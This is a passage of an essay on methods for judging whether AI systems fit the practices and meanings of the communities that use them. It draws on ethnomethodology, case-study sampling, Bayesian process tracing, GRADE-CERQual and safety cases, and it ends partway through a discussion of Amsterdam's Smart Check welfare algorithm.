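The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel found a way to study shared expectations without asking people to list them. In one exercise, described in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he had students behave like lodgers in their own homes for fifteen minutes to an hour. They were polite and formal and spoke only when spoken to. Most families were bewildered or angry. One mother demanded to know what had got into her child, who had asked permission to have a snack. Relatives tried to restore normality by finding explanations, such as illness or overwork.

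Few families would have listed "don't ask before you open the fridge" among their rules. The norm became visible when somebody broke it and others demanded an explanation. This is the strongest point in favour of the practice view. People have to show one another how they understood an action so that they can carry on together, and an observer can use the same evidence without knowing anyone's private thoughts or having a complete list of norms.

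Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, applied this approach to machines. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. Her transcripts have separate columns for user actions the machine could detect, such as pressing a button, and those it couldn't, such as discussing what an instruction meant. A user who had understood the instruction and one who was confused could press the same button, and the machine would respond as if both had understood it. The photocopier's record therefore had the same defect as the villages' logs, but the film also captured the actions the machine couldn't detect.

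In the two villages, the evaluator could observe what happens when the app is out of service for a week. Upper's households would probably phone each other and trade. If Lower's households start meeting again, the old practice has survived and the app has been suppressing it. If they wait for the committee head to issue a schedule, that suggests they regard the turns as his orders. Evaluators shouldn't cause such failures where people depend on a system, but they can plan to be present during updates and outages.

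Another of Garfinkel's experiments shows why an absence of breaches is weak evidence of fit. Ten students described a personal problem to someone they believed was a trainee counsellor, who could answer only yes or no. Garfinkel had set the answers in advance using random numbers. The students still found sensible advice in them, and when two answers conflicted, they looked for a reason the counsellor might have had. If people can do this for random answers, they can do it for a fluent chatbot that has misunderstood them. Duke's nurses did something similar when they made Sepsis Watch's alerts acceptable to doctors. An evaluator will see fewer breaches when people are better at this kind of repair.

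Taylor could also object that the evaluator still has to interpret the breach. A household may be angry because a neighbour asked for a swap or because the water came late. Seeing what calms them down could help, since an apology wouldn't make up for late water, but the evaluator would still be using one interpretation to check another.

### Divided communities, changing meanings and refusal

Sceptics point out that "the community" may not share any one meaning. In Lower, the meetings may have suited the older landowners, while widows were expected to keep quiet. The app might be the widows' first fair schedule. In that case, an evaluator who reports that it violates village custom is taking the landowners' side.

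Taylor's essay contains a partial answer. He distinguished common meanings from agreement, and thought common meanings often cause the bitterest disputes. Americans fight over freedom because it matters to all of them and they understand it differently. Similarly, Lower's widows and landowners can disagree about the meetings while both knowing what it means to speak at one. An evaluator can describe what the two groups share and report their verdicts separately, but this won't produce a single answer about whether the app fits.

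A harder problem is that AI can change the meanings by which people judge it. In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that systems built on narrow assumptions about values may destroy the practices that make those values meaningful. She cites Marcel Mauss's work on gifts. In many societies a recipient has to return a gift, but only after some time, because an immediate return would turn the gift into a transaction. If an AI assistant reminded everyone to repay favours the same day, a log would show that every favour was repaid. But after a few years, people might no longer understand why anyone used to wait, and they might say that the assistant suits them very well.

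In Lower, too, the app might pass an evaluation ten years from now because nobody under thirty has been to a meeting. To detect this, an evaluator can record people's criteria before the system arrives and later ask them to judge it by both the old and new criteria. If the app passes only by the new ones, the village has adapted to it. That isn't necessarily bad, since the widows may have had good reasons to abandon the old criteria, but the comparison at least reveals the change. Some changes take too long for this method to help. Schmer-Galunder recalls that German foresters planted trees in neat rows for timber and cleared away the undergrowth, and that the damage became visible only after several generations.

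Schmer-Galunder also questions whether values can be measured at all. She cites Norman Campbell's requirement that truly measurable quantities add up, as lengths do but love and justice don't. This is a good objection to averaging fit scores across villages. But Wallach and colleagues also count sorting things into categories and ranking them as measurement, and the objection doesn't rule those out. An evaluator can record that one schedule offends people and another doesn't without claiming to have measured units of offence. Schmer-Galunder herself calls for more appropriate metrics, so she doesn't completely reject measurement.

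Finally, some people don't want outsiders to study them. Schmer-Galunder notes that anthropologists developed many of their concepts while serving colonial administrations, which used these concepts to classify the people they ruled. In a 2007 article, the Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson wrote about "ethnographic refusal" in her own community of Kahnawà:ke. Some people she interviewed limited what they would say about membership, and she left out material that might have harmed the community's political claims.

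An evaluator who respects a community's refusal to take part may end up with no evidence about fit. The evaluator should then report that fit is unknown and not count the lack of complaints as a pass. The refusal doesn't prove misfit either, because people may reject the researcher but like the system. But a developer who needs evidence of fit to justify a deployment still doesn't have it.

### Attempts to write thick values down

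Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) hope to make meaning easier to check by giving it a structure. Their paper, *Full-Stack Alignment*, starts from a version of the identical-behaviour problem. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choice whether the cause is ambition or social pressure, and a list of preferences records only the choice. Written principles can be read in several ways. When a student asks a "helpful" chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, helping could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values, without prescribing which values people should hold.

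The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues designed. It works in three steps:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response.
2. The answers become values, which the method defines as criteria people use in choosing that aren't just means to something else.
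3. Participants judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. These judgements form a graph, from which an algorithm picks out the values that participants collectively consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

This lets a participant say whether the written value is really theirs, and a second group judge whether a chatbot's answer attends to it. But the 89% figure concerns fairness, so it doesn't show that the values fit any particular community, or that a chatbot guided by them would.

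The required format also partly determines how answers are interpreted. The researchers treat "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological slogan and expect the interview to uncover the values beneath it. Some participants who wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible arrived, on reflection, at values such as giving the girl a chance to consult trusted mentors. That may be what they cared about all along, but for some believers, obeying scripture is itself the value, and a mentor's advice is worth having only if it agrees with scripture. A method that recasts obedience as mentoring would miss what these believers meant, even though its results would look thick. The evaluator could test for this by showing the final values to members of the girl's church and asking what is missing. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

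Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, identify norms by how people respond to one another. They define a sanction as anything people say or do to convey social approval or disapproval. They call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages its opposite. The pattern has to hold among strangers across a large group. Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs, and others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People can't state an implicit norm in a standard form, but they agree on whether particular cases break it.

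Evaluators could test that agreement by checking whether people in Lower independently object to the same swap requests, as with the images that participants in the South Asian workshops found wrong without being able to say why.

Sanctions need interpretation too, which is this method's weak point. A raised eyebrow may express disapproval or surprise. Silence is even harder to interpret, because people may not bother to reproach software, or may blame whoever installed it. Leibo and colleagues also limit this kind of norm to dealings among strangers, since families and friends work out what is appropriate from their history together. An evaluator therefore couldn't use a general norm to judge whether Weerwi's "Yaay" speaks appropriately to a particular girl whose mother never discusses periods.

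Their most useful suggestion for divided communities is that accepted ways of resolving conflict hold societies together even when people don't agree on goals. An evaluator could therefore ask whether a system leaves those ways intact. In Lower, this would be a better question than whether everyone likes the schedule. The app would do badly, since it replaced the meeting where people settled disputes and gave them only a button. But this criterion tends to favour whoever does well under the existing procedure, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour.

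### Three senses of "test"

None of the methods can certify fit, which is the most demanding kind of test. The evaluator would have to show that no relevant practice or group has been overlooked and that the meanings won't soon change. A community can, however, formally accept a system. If Lower's meeting is the body entitled to decide about water and it agrees to keep the app, its decision makes the app accepted, just as a valid vote makes a candidate elected. An evaluator can verify that the meeting made this decision and that people were free to object. This certifies acceptance but not fit, because people may knowingly accept a system that fits badly if they need the water.

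Exposing a claim to refutation requires less than certifying it. The evaluator states a specific claim, such as "the app fits the way Lower settles water turns", and says in advance what would count against it. For example, several households might independently describe a swap request as an affront and avoid the button for that reason. A claim that the app "respects local culture" is too vague to refute. The app's defenders could still dispute the interpretation, so it helps if they agree beforehand on what would count as an affront. If a serious search finds no evidence against the claim, the evaluator has more reason to believe it but hasn't certified it.

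A comparison asks which of two designs fits better. Lower could try the present app for some weeks, then a version that only records what the meeting decides, and households could judge both by their own criteria. If politeness towards the committee head adds the same amount *b* to both ratings, it cancels out:

$$(q_1 + b) - (q_2 + b) = q_1 - q_2$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the ratings people would give if they spoke freely. It doesn't cancel if everyone knows which version he prefers. Trying one design may also change how people judge the next, since a meeting that has lapsed for a season may not resume. And the winner may still fit badly.

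| Method | Certify fit | Expose a claim of fit to refutation | Compare two designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No | Only for details with an agreed right answer, such as the shape of a landmark | Yes, on those details |
| Layered testing, as in ARIA | No | Weakly, because the organisers choose the questions | Yes, on behaviour in the session |
| Field trial | No | Yes, if the community chose or interpreted the outcome | Yes, and random assignment makes this the strongest comparison |
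| Ethnography | No | Yes, especially through repair work and breaches | With difficulty, because sites and periods differ in other ways |
| Participatory audit | No | Yes, for faults that participants can recognise and have evidence about | Yes, if participants apply the same standard to both |
| Community-set criteria | No, though the participants can give a dated verdict of their own | Yes, for the outputs they judge | Yes, for outputs, but less so for living with a system |
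| Panels, logs and AI interviews | No | They can raise a doubt for someone on site to investigate | Yes, on behaviour and stated reasons |

Combining methods can fill some of these gaps. An ethnographer could learn what a swap means in Lower, households could turn that meaning into criteria, and a trial could assign two designs at random across many similar villages. The trial would then compare the designs on something the community cares about. Its result would depend on the ethnographer's interpretation, so somebody should keep checking whether "affront" means the same thing in each village.

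### Where the four positions still disagree

People holding any of the four positions can accept that the villages' logs don't show whether the app fits. They could also agree to reject a claim of fit if Lower's households, speaking freely, called the app an insult. They would disagree if, after two years, nearly everyone in Lower said the app suited them, but an ethnographer who had lived there believed they had lost something important along with the meetings.

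Wallach and colleagues would want both sides to define what was lost and find indicators for it, such as how quickly neighbours now settle a quarrel. If good indicators showed no loss, that would count against the ethnographer's claim. Taylor would reply that the indicators may have missed what the meetings were. He wouldn't treat the villagers' own account as final either, since he thought people can misunderstand themselves and an interpreter may see their situation more clearly. Someone who follows Garfinkel and Suchman would distrust both the survey and the ethnographer's sense of loss, and would wait for a drought to see how people divide the water when the schedule no longer works. The sceptic would say that the app has helped to produce the contentment now used as evidence in its favour, and would ask who gave the ethnographer the right to say what the village has lost.

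An indicator or a drought could narrow this disagreement, but neither would resolve the dispute over authority, which is whether an outsider can ever be right about what a practice means when the people who live by it have heard the outsider's reasons and still disagree.

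## How much weight an ethnographic finding can bear

Readers may expect an ethnographer's interpretation to support more than it can, even when nobody disputes it. In the invented housing office, a researcher guessed that R. rewrites the AI's stock apology because tenants take the phrase to mean that no repair is coming. Suppose the researcher has since checked this with R., M. and several tenants, and they all agree. A council considering buying the same software could use the finding to support four different claims.

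The existence claim is that staff somewhere rewrite accurate AI drafts because of what a phrase means locally. The process claim is that staff avoid the phrase because they want tenants to believe them, and tenants have received apologies before with no repair afterward. The frequency claim is that a certain share of housing offices do this. The transfer claim is that it will happen in the council's own office, which the researcher has never visited. The finding's evidential weight, or how much it should change the council's confidence, is different for each claim.

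### Existence and process

A study of one office is enough to support the claim that a process or practice exists. In *How many cases do I need?*, the sociologist Mario Small (2009) argues that a single well-executed case study can justify this kind of claim.

A single case can also refute a general claim. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) uses Karl Popper's example that one black swan is enough to show that not all swans are white. Flyvbjerg found such a case in the Danish city of Aalborg, where leaders of business and city government had formed a secret council that effectively replaced the elected one for important planning decisions. If a vendor says that staff leave a draft alone when it contains no errors, R.'s case refutes that claim.

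Fieldwork supports process claims well because the researcher can watch events in order and ask about them at the time. The researcher might see R. keep the apology in a letter that gives a date for the plumber's visit and delete it from one that doesn't. A survey designer could ask about this too, but only if they already suspected that the date mattered.

Small draws on the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell to explain which wider hypotheses a single case can justify. In Small's example, a student studies one poor neighbourhood. If the student sees people taking cocaine in public and concludes that the average poor neighbourhood is the same, the conclusion rests on a sample of one. The student might also notice that, after a crime, residents with family nearby get organised while others stay indoors. This suggests that people's reaction to crime depends on their attachment to the place, and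 the student has seen a reason why it should. The hypothesis still needs testing elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the housing study supports the hypothesis that staff will rewrite apologies wherever tenants have learned to expect apologies instead of repairs, but it doesn't support the claim that most offices rewrite them.

### How often it happens

Small also imagines a student who interviews 35 working-class African Americans about immigration and wants to generalise to all of them. To estimate the answer to a single yes-or-no question within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, she would need

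$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

people chosen at random. Longer interviews don't make up for the shortage. Spending another 200 hours with one typical American would not show what share of Americans agree with her. If the Berkeley researchers had picked 40 interviewees at random from the company's 200 workers and half had felt busier, the margin of error would still have been about 14 points.

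A frequency also needs a denominator. Lin and colleagues point out that self-driving systems that cover more miles have more opportunities to crash, so crash counts alone can't show which system is safer. Likewise, an ethnographer who records twelve rewritten letters has to know how many drafts the staff opened. Someone on site can count both and calculate a rate for that office during those weeks, but the rate across offices is much harder to estimate.

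Suppose the software causes a serious breakdown at a share *p* of all sites, for example because tenants stop reporting damp. The chance that a researcher who visits *n* sites will find at least one breakdown is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every site is free of them. If breakdowns occur at one site in ten, a researcher who visits 11 sites, as in the Thai eye-screening study, has about a 69% chance of finding one. It takes 29 sites to raise the chance to 95%.

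The same formula shows how little a clean record rules out. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with 11 clean sites, set the chance of that result at 5%:

$$(1 - p)^{11} = 0.05 \implies p = 1 - 0.05^{1/11} \approx 0.24$$

A vendor can truthfully report that researchers visited eleven offices and found no breakdown, even if the software causes breakdowns in almost a quarter of offices. Rarer harms are even harder to find, and researchers would need to visit about 3,000 sites for a 95% chance of seeing a breakdown that occurs at one site in a thousand.

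These figures assume that the researcher chose the sites at random, that the sites are independent, and that the researcher would recognise a breakdown. Fieldwork usually violates all three assumptions.

Ethnographers rarely choose sites at random. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) explains that random sampling is seldom viable for a handful of cases, so researchers need to choose them for a purpose. *When less is more* (Ebbinghaus) adds that in comparisons between countries, the available cases already depend on history and politics. With AI, organisations can also refuse access, so eleven clean sites may be weaker evidence than the formula suggests. They are stronger evidence if the researcher chose overworked offices where the software was likely to fail.

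Sites are also often connected. Suppose the eleven offices belong to three councils, and the offices within each council share managers and training, so a breakdown affects all of a council's offices or none. The researcher has then made only three independent visits, and the chance of finding a breakdown that affects one council in ten falls from 69% to 27%.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy when the question is whether a system fits local meanings. If the researcher recognises a breakdown with probability *d*, the formula becomes

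$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

If *d* is one half, a study of 11 sites has a 43% chance of finding a breakdown that occurs at one site in ten, and finding none is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 48%. Someone who didn't know what a stock apology meant could spend a week beside R. and record no breakdown.

### Whether it will happen somewhere else

Transferability is the degree to which a finding from one setting can be expected to hold in another. In *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, the education researcher Egon Guba (1981) proposed judging it by comparing thick descriptions of the two settings. If they are alike in essential respects, the finding becomes a working hypothesis for the new setting, and Guba recommends testing it there to be safe. He also cites the psychologist Lee Cronbach's view that generalisations decay like radioactive material,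 until each is "more history than science". Findings about how staff correct a particular AI model may lose much of their validity within a few months.

Lincoln and Guba (1988), in *Criteria for Assessing Naturalistic Inquiries as Reports*, tell case-study writers to reject generalisability and avoid recommendations that resemble generalisations. The textbook publisher EdTech Books leaves readers to judge whether a finding applies to their own setting, because the researcher can't settle that alone. This makes sense, since a council reading the study knows its own office and the researcher doesn't. But a council that has already signed a contract has a reason to find whatever similarities or differences suit it when comparing its office with the one studied.

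Nobody can compare two offices in every respect, so the reader also has to know which similarities matter. The process claim helps identify them. If staff avoid the apology because tenants associate it with broken promises, the council should look at its own repair record more than the size of its office or the age of its staff. The researcher can also state where the finding should fail, for instance by predicting that staff will keep the apology in an office that puts a repair date in every letter.

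Flyvbjerg is more optimistic and thinks researchers can often generalise from one case if they choose it well. For example, a medical clinic that wanted to know whether working with organic solvents causes brain damage examined a single workplace that followed every safety rule, because damage there would probably mean damage at less careful workplaces too. A researcher who suspects that AI-drafted letters alienate tenants could similarly start with an office that repairs homes promptly and has time to check each draft. If tenants feel dismissed even there, tenants of other offices probably will too.

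But it's easy to misjudge such a case. Flyvbjerg chose Aalborg because rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. He reasoned that if planners gave way to powerful interests in Aalborg, they would do so everywhere. Halfway through the study, he discovered that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much stronger than its equivalents elsewhere. His approach therefore relies on the comparison that Guba recommends, but the researcher has to make part of it before the fieldwork, when less is known.

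Small recommends choosing each new case in light of the previous ones. After the first housing office, the researcher could visit another with a long record of broken promises, where the explanation predicts that staff will rewrite apologies. The next could be an office that repairs homes promptly, where the explanation predicts that they won't. If staff at the prompt office delete the apology too, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A series of successful predictions would make the explanation more credible without showing how common the practice is. If three offices out of four behaved as expected, that wouldn't mean the explanation holds 75% of the time.

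### Updating on one observation

Bayes's rule shows how far one observation should change someone's confidence. Suppose the council thinks there is a 20% chance that the software fits badly with its office's practice. A researcher then hears staff mocking a draft's wording because of what it means to tenants. If this is six times as likely where the software fits badly as where it fits well, the odds and the new probability are

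$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 6 = 1.5, \qquad \frac{1.5}{1 + 1.5} = 0.6$$

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 imaginary offices. The software fits badly in 20 of them, and staff mock the drafts in 30% of those, or 6 offices. It fits well in the other 80, and staff mock the drafts in 5% of those, or 4 offices. A researcher would hear the mockery in 10 offices, and the software fits badly in 6 of them.

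Political scientists use similar reasoning in process tracing, which tests an explanation of a single case by looking for evidence that should exist if the explanation is true. They classify tests by what passing or failing would show. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing adds little support. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, and failing weakens it only slightly. A straw-in-the-wind test shifts confidence a little either way, while a doubly decisive test supports one explanation and excludes the others. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (Spring 2014) notes that the scheme draws informally on Bayesian logic.

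The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts from a 20% chance of bad fit.

| Test | What the researcher looks for | Chance of seeing it if the fit is bad | Chance if the fit is good | Confidence in bad fit if seen | Confidence if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Staff use fewer drafts than a month ago | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | Staff change at least some drafts | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
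| Smoking gun | Staff mock a draft for what its wording means to tenants | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Doubly decisive | Staff and tenants, asked separately, call the same drafts a brush-off | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, warns that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. The example in the table might not qualify, because staff and tenants could have heard the complaint from each other.

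The hardest part is finding the probabilities. According to *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, the analyst combines existing generalisations with observations from the case. The 5% in the smoking-gun row has to come from knowledge of offices where drafts fit well. A researcher could ask how often staff mocked the letter templates they used before the AI arrived. If they mocked those just as much, the observation is about as likely whether or not the drafts fit well, and the council should hardly change its mind. Often there is no such record, and the researcher has to use judgement to set the number.

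Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, accept this and treat probabilities as rational degrees of belief based on limited information. They reworked Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites, replacing its process-tracing tests with explicit Bayesian analysis. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, reports a colleague's remark that researchers had to make these judgements anyway and Bayesian analysis makes them visible. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but 60% still looks more precise than it is. A researcher should report the range, which here runs from 33% if mockery is only twice as likely where the fit is bad to 75% if it is twelve times as likely.

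The numbers are also easy to abuse, because someone who chooses the likelihoods after the fieldwork can produce almost any conclusion. Another mistake is counting the same evidence more than once. If three employees repeat one story and the researcher multiplies the odds by six for each of them, confidence rises from 20% to 98%, although the researcher has learned little more than the first employee said.

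A less obvious problem is that a single incident is weaker evidence when it comes from long fieldwork. Suppose the chance of hearing such mockery on any given day is 6% where the fit is bad and 1% where it is good. On a single day chosen in advance, hearing it is six times as likely with a bad fit. But over 70 days, the researcher has about a 99% chance of hearing it at least once where the fit is bad and a 51% chance where it is good. The ratio is now only about two, so a report that mentions one vivid incident should raise the council's confidence that the fit is bad to 33%. The council can draw a stronger conclusion if the researcher also reports how many of the 70 days it happened on. To prevent the other abuses, the researcher can write down the likelihoods before starting and ask somebody who favours the software to supply their own.

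### Weighing several studies with GRADE-CERQual

When several ethnographies and interview studies address the same question, reviewers can use GRADE-CERQual, an approach for rating confidence in findings from reviews of qualitative research. *Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions* sets out its four components:

- Methodological limitations are problems in the design or conduct of the studies that contributed to a finding.
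- Relevance is how far their evidence applies to the people, setting and phenomenon in the review's question.
- Coherence is how well the data fit the finding.
- Adequacy concerns how rich the data are and how much there is.

Reviewers rate each finding separately, because the same flaw in a study can matter a lot for one finding and hardly at all for another. *Systematic mapping of existing tools to appraise methodological strengths and limitations*, a review of checklists for qualitative research, explains that the aim is to assess how a study's flaws affect confidence in an individual finding, rather than to grade the whole study.

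Suppose reviewers ask how AI-drafted letters fit the work of housing offices, and find four studies. In study A, a researcher spent eight months in one housing office and interviewed 20 staff and six tenants the staff had suggested. Study B consists of interviews with 12 employees of another housing office, all chosen by the vendor. In study C, a researcher watched nine people in a benefits office for three weeks. Study D consists of short written interviews with 30 housing staff in ten councils. The reviewers might rate two findings as follows.

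| Component | Staff rewrite openings to show that a person has read the letter (A, B, C and D) | Tenants take a stock apology to mean that no repair is coming (A only) |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Minor concerns. The vendor's choice of interviewees in B probably made rewriting look rarer | Moderate concerns. Staff may have suggested tenants who share their views |
| Relevance | Minor concerns. C comes from a benefits office | Minor concerns. The setting is right, but it is a single office |
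| Coherence | Minor concerns. Some staff in D send drafts unchanged, but only when they are behind | Moderate concerns. Two of the six tenants read the apology as ordinary politeness, and nobody knows why |
| Adequacy | No concerns | Serious concerns. There are only six tenants |
| Overall confidence | High | Low |

Study A is the most thorough of the four studies, yet the finding that relies on it alone gets the lower confidence rating. High confidence in the other finding means that it probably describes a real practice, but none of the four components measures how common that practice is among offices.

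The exceptions affect the two findings differently because the reviewers can explain only one of the exceptions. *Perception and lived experience of movement in patients with fibromyalgia*, a review that uses the approach, also judges coherence partly by whether variation between studies has a plausible explanation.

There is no formula for combining the components, so another team might call the first finding moderate. Reviewers reduce this problem by checking one another. In the review *Health workers' perceptions and experiences of using mHealth technologies*, three authors rated confidence in the findings as high, moderate, low or very low, and a fourth reviewed 40% of the ratings. In *Do women prefer caesarean sections?*, the reviewers started every finding at high confidence and lowered the rating when they had concerns. A sceptic could object that this puts the burden of proof on whoever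 doubts a finding, because the rating stays high if nobody notices a flaw. None of the four components directly covers missing studies. If councils with failing software refused to admit researchers, a review would find a coherent set of reassuring reports.

### When a trial and an ethnography disagree

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 40 housing offices either to use AI-drafted letters or to carry on as before. Replies go out five days sooner in the AI group, and repeat complaints fall by 30%. Meanwhile, an ethnographer in one of the AI offices reports that the drafts fit badly and that staff rewrite many of them.

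The trial showed that the software made replies faster on average, while the ethnographer described what staff do to make the letters acceptable. Both findings can be right, since staff may save more time on typing than they spend on rewriting. A manager who dismissed the ethnography because "the trial showed that the software works" would be mistaken, because the trial didn't measure how well the software fits the work.

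Sometimes the trial corrects the ethnography. If the ethnographer also reports that the software has made staff busier, the comparison offices can show whether staff without it are just as busy, perhaps because a wet winter brought more complaints about damp. A trial can also show that a problem is real but small. An ethnographer can easily notice staff spending ten minutes on rewriting, but can't observe the hour they saved by not starting from a blank page.

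Fieldwork can also correct a trial. It may reveal that staff in the comparison offices were pasting letters into a public chatbot, so the comparison group was using AI too. It may also explain who is missing from the results. *Retention in trials* reviews qualitative studies of the reasons people give for leaving trials. If tenants who feel insulted by the letters also ignore the trial's questionnaire, the remaining answers will make the letters seem better received than they were.

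The most serious conflict is over why repeat complaints fell. The developer interprets the fall as a sign that the letters resolved more problems, but the ethnographer has met tenants who read the apology, concluded that nobody was coming and stopped writing. A bigger trial would measure the fall more precisely, but it would not show why tenants stopped complaining.

Small describes similar disputes in research on poverty and migration. In 1986, Signithia Fordham and John Ogbu published a study of Black pupils in a Washington school and the accusation of "acting white". Later critics asked whether the few dozen pupils Fordham and Ogbu had interviewed were statistically representative of Black students in the United States. The objection is strong against a claim about how common the accusation is, but it doesn't show that the researchers misunderstood what happened at the school. Survey researchers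 likewise complained that ethnographies of migrants with close ties to their home countries provided little information about migrants without such ties. That gap matters for estimating how many migrants have these ties or explaining what causes them, but much less for explaining how people maintain them.

Always ranking trials above fieldwork has advantages, because randomisation protects against biases that no one has thought of, and a fixed ranking stops people from choosing whichever study they like. However, a single case can provide many tests of an explanation. The psychologist Donald Campbell held in the 1960s that single-case studies had almost no scientific value, but Flyvbjerg recounts that he had reversed his view by 1975. Campbell had come to think that an explanation of one feature of a place also implies dozens of other things about it, and that a researcher who knows the place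 well will drop the explanation if most of these turn out to be false.

A ranking of evidence makes sense only for a particular question. A sound trial should outweigh an ethnographer's impression of the software's average effect on reply times, but it should count for very little on what an apology means to tenants, because it didn't investigate that. Guba thought that no approach is best for every inquiry, and Flyvbjerg holds that the choice of method should depend on the problem. People can still misuse this flexibility, so both sides should agree on the question before they compare the evidence.

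They should next check that the trial and the ethnography cover the same offices, period, software version and definition of a complaint, since a difference in any of these could explain the conflict. If the conflict remains, they need to check something that the two interpretations predict differently. In the housing example, they could compare completed repairs in the two groups of offices and visit tenants who complained once and then stopped. If repairs rose and the tenants' walls are dry, the developer's interpretation could still be right. If repairs didn't rise and the walls are still damp, the ethnographer was right about what the tenants' silence meant, even though the trial counted the complaints correctly.

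## Using the findings in deployment and safety decisions

A council that accepts the ethnographer's account of the stock apologies still has to decide what to do about its software. It could cancel the contract, keep the software on condition that staff read every draft before sending it, or ask the vendor to put a repair date in every letter. If the council has argued that the software is safe for tenants, the finding may also undermine one of the premises of that argument.

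### Testing the premise that a person reviews every alert

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many safety cases for AI include a premise such as "a person reviews every alert". Amsterdam made a similar claim about Smart Check, software that chose which welfare applications to investigate. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether each flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city also promised to train staff not to trust the software too much. These are claims about what people do, so testing the software cannot confirm them.

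Suppose a model like this wrongly flags 10% of applicants, and an employee who reads the file properly catches 80% of the mistakes. If employees properly read a share *r* of the flagged files, the share of applicants they wrongly send for investigation is

$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.8r)$$

This is 2% when they read every file and 6% when they read half, though even then the log may record that somebody opened and closed every file.

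If an observer sees one employee approve an alert after reading only the score, the claim that staff review every alert is false. One case doesn't show how often this happens, so the next step is to count. Seeing no such approvals is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because staff may read more carefully while someone is watching. The premise can also fail when staff do review every alert. In London, Fussey and Murray saw that police sometimes stopped people before the control room had finished its assessment.

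The city could give staff more time, or hide the score until an employee has written their own assessment of the file. It could also weaken the premise to "employees read at least 95% of flagged files" and check this by planting files with known mistakes. If none of these works, the city has to drop the premise and see whether the rest of the argument still supports using the software.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

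Organisations can also receive a warning, discuss it properly and still get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*, recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned hours earlier that cold weather endangered the rubber O-ring seals. The engineers didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

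*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. The usual explanation had been that managers under pressure knowingly took a reckless risk. Problems with the booster joints had been known since 1977. Each time a new sign of danger appeared, people at NASA acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. Their fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. But each review took the risk accepted in the previous one as its standard, and nobody noticed how far the standard had moved. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

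The same thing could happen to the premise about alerts. Suppose a manager learns that staff leave 5% of alerts unread and decides this is tolerable. If the share then grows by a fifth every month, each monthly report looks much like the last, but after a year it has reached

$$5\% \times 1.2^{12} \approx 45\%$$

A manager who compares each report with the original promise will notice departures from it much sooner. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a book summary for people who work on patient safety, adds that knowledge at NASA was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy. An ethnographer who moves between such groups may be the only person who hears all the warnings.

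### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, in a scandal involving an algorithm. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city began designing Smart Check, a welfare AI system, in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records or visit a home unannounced, and applicants may have to wait longer for money they urgently need.

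Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and used a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections. The Council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without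 transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables, then continued without the Council, which had stopped taking part.

The first bias tests went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model:

| What the figure measures | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
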